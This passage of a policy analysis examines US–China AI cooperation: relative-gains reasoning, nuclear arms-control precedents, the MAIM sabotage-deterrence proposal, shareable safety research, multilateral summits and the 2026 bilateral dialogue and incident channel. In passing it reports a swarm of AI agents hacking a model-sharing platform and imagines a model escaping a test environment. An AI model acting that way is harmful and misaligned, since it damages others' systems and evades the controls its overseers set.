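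Suppose the United States and China consider sharing methods for protecting AI models from theft and misuse. The United States would gain 3 and China, which has more to learn, would gain 5, a gap of 2. If *k* is 1, Washington subtracts the gap from its own gain, values the agreement at 1, and accepts. If *k* is 2, it subtracts twice the gap, values the agreement at −1, and refuses, even though it would gain 3.

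| Agreement | US gain | Chinese gain | Who might refuse | Refuses if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing ways to protect models | 3 | 5 | United States | 1.5 |
| Freezing the size of training runs | 6 | 2 | China | 0.5 |
| Incident channel | 2 | 2 | Neither | – |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of each gap is plausible, because shared knowledge helps the country that is behind and a freeze helps the one that is ahead. A thaw would lower *k*, which would matter most for the freeze and not at all for the incident channel. The governments could also close a gap by linking issues. If China gave up something worth 1 to the United States in return for the shared methods, each would gain 4.

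Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states. This concern matters much less when there are more than two competitors, or when the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by competing whatever the other does. The contest over advanced AI is close to a two-state case, so the number of competitors does little to reduce the obstacle.

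The contest may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman, and by Young, who consider it a trust dilemma. In their view, a race makes war and loss of control so much more likely that each country would rather hold back, as long as the other did too.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and restraint while its rival races at 0. If it thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*. It should choose restraint only if *p* is above two-thirds. Better relations or good inspections could raise *p* that far. But if the government valued racing alone at 5, racing would be worth more however much it trusted its rival.

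So the case for détente depends partly on how dangerous leaders think it would be to win. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggests that he does not see much danger in it. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. (The Trump administration uses the same word for AI in general.)

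### Whether a lead can do harm

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell, another political scientist, modeled states that care only about how well they do themselves but have to consider whether a rival could later use a larger gain against them. In his model, cooperation fails when force is worth using, but the same two states can cooperate when the losses from fighting would be too great.

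In the example of shared protection methods, the United States gains 3 and China gains 5. If China's advantage of 2 later let it force a concession worth 4, the United States would lose 1 overall and should refuse to cooperate. But if China would lose 6 by forcing the concession, it would not try, and the United States could safely cooperate.

The question for AI is therefore how much harm a lead could do. The worst possibility is a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let one country get its way on everything indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as deeply uncertain but warns that foreign governments may fear it anyway, and may be tempted to attack before an American lead becomes permanent. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways superintelligence might create such an advantage, by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by designing an impenetrable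 missile defense. They also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven. He doubts that either country will reach a single moment of overwhelming advantage, because discoveries have to be tested and new weapons have to be built in factories. If he and Fearon are right, the two governments can tolerate each other's gains from most kinds of cooperation.

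A country can also make itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build up its resilience and its ability to counter AI-enabled forces, instead of relying on winning the race. The United States could do this without an agreement with China or a détente, and by Powell's reasoning, doing so would make agreements easier to accept. But Mazarr's version of resilience includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would make it harder for inspectors to verify limits.

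### How governments came to limit nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were as central to power in the Cold War as AI is likely to become, and the superpowers still limited them, though not while the United States had a monopoly. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed on Washington's behalf that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections were working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first, because the plan would have stopped the Soviet program while the Americans still had bombs. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

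By the time of SALT I, each country had enough missiles on submarines and in silos to destroy the other even after being attacked. A few hundred extra missiles could no longer win a war, so neither side had much to fear from having somewhat fewer. SALT I fits Powell's argument well, and it shows that countries can limit a technology even when it is important to national power. But the superpowers were limiting forces they had in excess, and each kept the ability to destroy the other.

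*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this situation with the race to build AI that matches or exceeds people. In its nuclear model, a state considering a first strike has a probability *π* of destroying the rival's arsenal. If it fails, it suffers damage *D* in retaliation, and it pays a cost *I* either way. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

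(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a state with a 90 percent chance of success would strike for any prize above about 12, while a state with a 10 percent chance would strike only for a prize above 910. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make waiting safe.

In the model, AI offers no such protection, because the first country to build the system and keep control of it would dominate the other completely. If the first country lost control, the other would suffer too. Waiting is therefore dangerous, so both sides race. But this conclusion comes mostly from the assumption of complete domination. A country with nuclear submarines that its rival's AI could not find could still retaliate.

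AI is harder to limit than nuclear warheads, partly because it is difficult to check what a rival has built. Extra warheads also eventually became useless, while nobody knows of a point beyond which more capable AI would stop being useful. A limit on AI would also cost companies revenue, whereas a limit on warheads saves money because they earn nothing.

### Restraint through threats of sabotage

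*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence meant to restrain hostile countries without any trust between them. It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project, and since each government would know this, none would dare to start. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

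The sabotage would begin with secret attempts to spoil a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt now because the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily and most companies have lax security. They suggest drawing a red line at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without people. They also expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, since governments under threat have a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

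If MAIM worked, the United States and China could limit the most dangerous AI projects without détente. Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM is the opposite of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first on uncertain evidence.

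*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superhuman AI, criticizes the red line. AI is taking over AI research step by step, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. Sabotage might also only delay a project, because developers can restart from a saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could reach. The plan is also partly circular, because governments are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to threaten it. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see.

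Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also think vague red lines can deter. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no country has tested that threat by taking down the US power grid. Their claim for MAIM is fairly modest, since they want it to provide some years of delay until governments can verify limits.

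But those years might not be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if companies protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. MAIM would also make an incident channel more necessary, but governments would be less likely to use it. A government whose training run failed would urgently want to know whether its rival was responsible. Yet a government that reported losing control of a powerful model might give its rival a reason to attack the project. MAIM could replace some of the trust that détente would provide, but the two governments would still need to talk, and would have to do so under worse conditions.

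### Which safety work rivals can share

Limits on powerful models may be inseparable from the contest for power, but much safety work does not limit anything. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of research by the risks that working with a rival would bring. They asked whether the work would

- make the most advanced AI anywhere more capable;
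- help the rival more than the country sharing the work;
- reveal other secrets that matter to national security;
- give the rival an opening to do harm, such as hiding a flaw in shared software.

| Area | More capable AI | Help to the rival | Secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
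| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They concluded that protocols and verification methods were the easier areas, though they did not advise against the other two. The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and most of the differences between them are small.

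Verification methods rank well because a way to prove how much computing power a company used to train a model does not improve the model. Inspectors might still learn about a data center's hardware and security. Governments can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on what inspectors may see, as they did in the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed surveillance flights only with certified sensors of a set resolution. However, the rating covers research on these methods, not the limits they would verify. American and Chinese scientists could develop an excellent way to check the size of training runs while their governments still refused to limit it.

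Standards for incident reports fall under protocols, and the two countries could agree on them without sharing secrets, but an actual report reveals more. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A useful warning about such an attack would describe how it spread and how to block it. It could leave out how OpenAI built the agents, but it would still reveal to a rival what they could do.

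Evaluations are harder to share because the techniques that testers use to bring out a model's abilities can also improve its performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers now build into their reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability also exposes specialist knowledge and gives anyone who wants that ability a target. Some evaluation work is less sensitive, such as tests for false answers, or ways to tell whether a model did well only because it had seen the questions in training.

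Bucknall and colleagues did not rate training methods, which would probably have received the worst rating. Their example of safety work that also improves performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The method makes a model less likely to give harmful answers and also a better product. A country that taught its rival a better version of the method would also be helping that rival compete.

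In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The closest equivalent for AI may be software that monitors a model from outside and stops it when it behaves dangerously. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly test such software with less risk than they could jointly test the models themselves.

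### Accusations and talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have so far discussed AI risk while openly fighting over AI capability. Before the May summit in Beijing, a White House memorandum accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to create. The two presidents still agreed to hold AI talks.

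On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies they accused of the copying, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation "groundless". Twelve days later, Lim and Kok report, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the two governments had established the AI dialogue and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting incidents.

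This is good evidence that talks and a plan for an incident channel can survive a bitter dispute over the technology itself. It is weaker evidence that closer cooperation can, since the same dispute could obstruct it. A foreign laboratory that tests a model needs to send it questions and collect the answers, and distillation works the same way on a larger scale. American companies that suspect Chinese developers of copying their models will hesitate to give Chinese testers generous access.

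Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". A government worried about relative gains would be expected to behave this way, because a comfortable lead makes it safe to talk but gives the leading country little reason to accept limits. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Advocates of a slowdown share some of this concern. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in an essay that also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world.

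The size of the American lead depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index, cited by Fudan University, shows the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China. If the talks depend on a clear American lead, they could become harder to defend in Washington as Chinese models improve. The nuclear precedent suggests that real limits might become easier to agree on at the same time, because neither country would be asking the other to accept permanent inferiority.

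Chinese officials, by contrast, say they take AI safety seriously but object to measures that would keep China from catching up. After the May summit, the foreign ministry spoke of promoting the "development and governance" of AI together, and Xi had already told Biden in 2024 that China's right to development was a red line. Fudan University describes the American debate as one about maintaining dominance and keeping China behind. On that view, a freeze on training, like the chip controls, looks like a way to hold China back.

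An incident channel avoids most of this dispute. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to establish strategic trust first. It would also be about as useful to the country behind as to the one ahead, so neither has much reason to withdraw when the lead changes.

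## Multilateral venues as a way around the bilateral deadlock, 2023 to 2026

After their Geneva meeting in May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held no official bilateral talks on AI for two years. Their diplomats still met at AI summits and at the United Nations, where they sometimes approved the same text. If these multilateral meetings can produce real cooperation, the two countries may not need a broader détente or a bilateral agreement.

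### How a wider venue could help

A third country can raise a subject that neither rival wants to be seen raising. South Korea did this in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, China and Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei"). As host in 2025, it proposed a five-year AI Initiative, which the leaders approved on 1 November, according to MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* (2025). Financial News (2025) reports that negotiators struggled to reconcile American and Chinese views on the summit's main declaration. They left direct support for the World Trade Organization to a separate ministers' statement, so the trade dispute did not delay the AI text.

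Multilateral agreements are also less embarrassing to sign. A president who accepts a rival's proposal in bilateral talks appears to give way, but accepting a host's draft together with 20 or 190 other governments looks like ordinary diplomacy. The text can also survive a quarrel, because neither country can cancel a UN resolution by refusing to meet the other.

However, a draft that dozens of governments must approve tends to include only what the least willing of them will accept. In the precedents, the wider agreement also extended an earlier bilateral one. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before other countries signed it, and the US–China climate announcement of 2014 came a year before the Paris Agreement.

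### Who signed what

In the table, a "general promise" is a parallel promise too vague for anyone to break clearly.

| Result | United States | China | Place on the scale of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | General promise |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Talks |
| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | General promise |
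| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | General promise |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Parallel promise |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founder | Not a member | Exchange of testing methods |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | General promise |
| APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | Approved | Approved | General promise |
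| A Coruña statement on military AI, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Parallel promise |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | General promise |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Sent a White House adviser | Sent its Geneva ambassador | Talks |

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, over the objections of some British politicians. On 1 November 2023, two weeks after Washington widened its chip controls, the United States and China were among 28 countries that agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI (UK government, 2023). The countries promised to keep talking and to meet again in 2024 (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* only "encourages" developers to be open about how they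 measure and control dangerous abilities. The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China backed testing new models before release.

At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 others in promising to define the severe risks that, if not reduced, would stop them from releasing a model. The promise was unenforceable but more specific than anything the two governments had signed together.

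In 2024 the United States and China also each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted the American resolution, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, by consensus on 21 March. It adopted the Chinese one, on helping poorer countries to build and use AI, without a vote on 1 July, according to the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The draft of 25 June, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), does not list the United States among the first co-sponsors, so the United States must have joined within the week.

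The Chinese resolution also called for an "open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment" (Zhang, 2024, *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*). Chinese diplomats could quote that phrase against the chip controls, but Washington still tightened them five months later. Bloomberg (2024) called the resolution largely symbolic. It avoided military AI, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out, and so did the American resolution.

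The pattern changed at the Paris summit of February 2025, where China signed the final statement with about 60 other countries, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against heavy regulation and against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain said the statement had too little practical detail and did not adequately address national security. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the leading American delegate, nevertheless told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

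The state of US–China relations explains little of this record. Both countries signed at Bletchley when relations were poor. The United States refused to sign in Paris after a change of president, and it stayed wary of international bodies after its relations with Beijing had improved. As with climate, better relations were not enough to secure an agreement that Washington did not want.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

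In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, China voted in favor and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel's first report appeared just before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarize its findings for the Brookings Institution in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. About 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, and 15 percent is in China. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies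 because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Dialogue. The American speaker, Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, stressed economic growth and wider use of AI. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and said countries should be free to choose AI products without taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The American position gives the UN little to do, while China's would give it a leading role in governing a technology in which the United States is ahead.

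Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with a call for inclusive, collaborative governance and for practical measures instead of abstract principles. It produced no commitments by the United States or China. A second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate beyond it.

Part of the difficulty is that most governments came mainly for help with building AI capacity. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank such help first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A country with hardly any advanced chips has good reason to ask for access before limits, but third countries that set the agenda this way may not steer the two powers toward the risks that worry them most.

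APEC shows the same preference. A forum in Chengdu on 24 July issued APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which encourages members to share their experience of responsible AI. In Shenzhen in November, APEC leaders adopted a statement on digital technology, jobs and prosperity, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). The joint declaration that Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued the same day did not include AI among its four points, according to EconoTimes' *Xi, Putin and Trump Hold First Trilateral Summit, Issue Peace Declaration* (2026).

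### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the military use of AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible use. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action" that included a request for governments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States and about 60 other countries endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a statement on human responsibility for AI weapons, but the United States and China did not.

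The United States and China agreed on only the vaguest of the three texts. This does not prove that they objected to the detail in the others, since the Trump administration had become suspicious of such statements in general. The hosts could put military AI on the agenda, but they had nothing to offer a government that expected to lose a military advantage by agreeing.

### Rival structures

China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. According to TechInformed, Xi promoted it that autumn at the Gyeongju summit, which also approved South Korea's AI Initiative. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation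 Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

WAICO plans to train people in poorer countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's role in governing AI. Chinese state television promised that members would face no "unnecessary" limits on their own AI development, according to Haikou Net's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). That makes WAICO easy to join but unlikely to restrain China. By early December there was no public sign that it had begun work. In mid-November, Xiong's *Riding the wave of innovation* (2026) still referred to Xi's July announcement of its creation.

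The most technical body on the American side is the network of AI safety institutes, government offices that test advanced models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. The members ran the same tests on the same models and found that small differences in method could change the results. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". By then China had formed a counterpart from several of its research institutions, but it remained outside the network.

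The network is the only multilateral result in the table that got as far as exchanging testing methods, and it did so without China. Members probably found it easier to share tests because most were American allies. Adding China could make the network more useful for global safety, but it could also make members more cautious about what they disclose. A British or Singaporean institute could test a general method with the United States and China separately.

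Washington also leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, when Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. Participants in a Brookings discussion that July worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage countries to see AI governance as a contest between two camps, according to Tanner and colleagues. They also described WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments.

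Countries can still work with both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Governments that want both American chips and Chinese training have a reason to resist any demand to choose. They could still have to follow two sets of standards if the United States and China disagree about how AI agents should work or how developers should report accidents.

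### Whether shared science has to come first

If wider bodies mostly reproduce the rivalry, the two governments might do better to skip them. The UN panel offers some support for this view. Song Haitao, one of its Chinese members, presented part of the report in Geneva and praised China's work on building AI capacity in developing countries, according to *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026). The praise may have been fair, but it was also his government's main argument for leading AI governance.

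Defenders can reply that negotiators need a common account of the dangers before they can agree on what to do, and some evidence suggests that multilateral venues can help produce one. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international report on AI safety from independent scientists, with an advisory panel that included a Chinese representative. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law and guide Chinese efforts to track such problems. If they are right, a multilateral report changed how China classifies AI risks but did not limit what the country builds.

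Common categories would especially help an incident channel. If American officials counted a model's escape from a test environment as an incident and Chinese officials counted only actual damage, the Americans would keep sending warnings that the Chinese thought unnecessary. But Washington and Beijing agreed to set up their channel in September 2026 without settling which incidents it would cover. Shared definitions therefore seem more important for making a channel work than for agreeing to have one.

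Progress in multilateral venues also depends on bilateral cooperation. The same participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much that September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when a freely downloadable model causes an incident. The two countries together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the panel's figures, so they can make almost any wider limit meaningless by staying out.

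### From a multilateral text to a bilateral one

In its account of the November 2024 Lima summit, the White House presented the leaders' agreement on AI risk as building partly on their co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions. The resolutions were of modest use because they recorded agreement without creating any obligation, but they let Biden and Xi present AI as a subject on which their governments had already worked together.

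The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons had multilateral precedents. The United States, Britain and France promised human control of nuclear decisions in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Seoul blueprint used very similar language in September 2024. That wording covered both actions that inform a nuclear decision and actions that carry it out. China did not endorse the blueprint, but it accepted the narrower Lima sentence two months later.

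Nobody outside the two governments knows whether the Seoul text helped produce the Lima one. China has not said which part of the blueprint it disliked, and Biden's officials had been asking China directly for the nuclear promise since May. The multilateral meetings at least gave Beijing tested wording that it could narrow. Similarly, in 2026 both powers did not join the A Coruña statement in February, but in November their presidents promised each other that humans would be involved in military decisions that use AI.

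## The trade truce and the AI dialogue, 2025 to December 2026

Trump and Xi made their promise on military AI at their third meeting of the year. In the spring of 2025, their governments had come close to ending most trade with each other.

### From the tariff war to Busan

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods several times starting in February 2025. By mid-April the new tariffs had reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods and 125 percent on American goods entering China, rates few importers could pay. In May negotiators in Geneva cut them to 30 and 10 percent for a trial period, which they later extended. The arrangement nearly collapsed in the autumn, when the United States widened its export blacklist, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

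Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the American terms. The United States cut its fentanyl tariffs by 10 percentage points, kept its general tariff on Chinese goods at 10 percent, and suspended the wider blacklist for a year. China suspended its October rare earth controls and its retaliatory tariffs, and promised to buy at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year through 2028.

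The White House overstated China's concessions. It announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals, but Beijing kept the licensing rules it had introduced in April 2025. The American terms included nothing on AI risk. Both governments approved APEC's AI Initiative two days later, but the truce alone was not enough to restart their own official talks on AI, which did not take place for almost another year.

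### The Beijing summit, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In Cold War arms control, strategic stability meant that neither side could gain by striking first. Here the phrase has a looser, political meaning, and each government has adapted it. In May the United States based its version on "fairness and reciprocity". By November Xi had added "respect", which Chinese officials usually take to include respect for their position on Taiwan. Bessent, meanwhile, spoke of "balance", meaning mainly trade. CSIS thought Xi was using the phrase to prolong the truce and gain time, because China's economy was weak and Beijing wanted to hold off new tariffs and export controls.

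The White House left the agreement to talk about AI out of its official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which lists aircraft, beef, and two new bodies, the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment. Two days after the summary appeared, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. This confirmed earlier remarks by Bessent, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

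Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes remarks Bessent and Trump made on American television. Bessent expected the two countries to set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Trump wanted "some guardrails" but thought they would be hard to add while the two countries were competing. Geopolitechs also suggests that China treated the 2024 talks in Geneva partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate talks. If Beijing still sees AI talks this way, it has a reason to hold them while relations are good and to stop them when relations worsen.

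The two governments continued to punish each other's companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the visit, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces. Washington also sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies to ignore those sanctions. In June, China put ten American organizations on its export control list, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the Chinese news site Guancha reported. China also barred 46 American companies from government purchasing in response to the Pentagon labeling Chinese technology firms as military-linked. Neither government withdrew from the AI dialogue, though it had not yet met.

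Bessent, who was to lead the American side, told a New York audience in June that the biggest risk in AI was that China would get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Less than two weeks before the first round, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

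### New York, September 2026

The first round was on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. Bessent described this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Li called the talks "not bad", and Beijing did not say that day whether it accepted the proposal.

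Greer said that the discussion did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Chinese officials had used the AI meeting in Geneva two years earlier to protest against those controls, so their willingness to attend on these terms was a real change, if Greer's account is complete. But they gave up less than it seems, because they could still raise chips with the same Americans as a trade issue. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), also lists AI among the economic and trade issues.

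In 2024 officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry led the talks in Geneva. Bessent and He have more political weight than those officials, and they already negotiate with each other regularly. But both are economic officials, and an AI alert would require quick decisions about computer networks and possibly armed forces.

### The Washington agreement in two versions

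Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. When it ended, the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
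| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two accounts match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording. This is some progress since the 2023 Woodside summit, when the accounts differed.

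The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government went on calling it AI. Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, the difference matters little unless the two governments later disagree about which systems the channel covers. The difference over timing is also small. Read strictly, the meeting was due before November in the American wording and during November in the Chinese wording, so either way the governments should have met by November 30.

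The two governments described the dialogue differently. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The American side worried that talks would lead to regulation, while the Chinese side associated them with developing the technology, and neither was asking for limits on powerful models.

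The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What the channel still lacks

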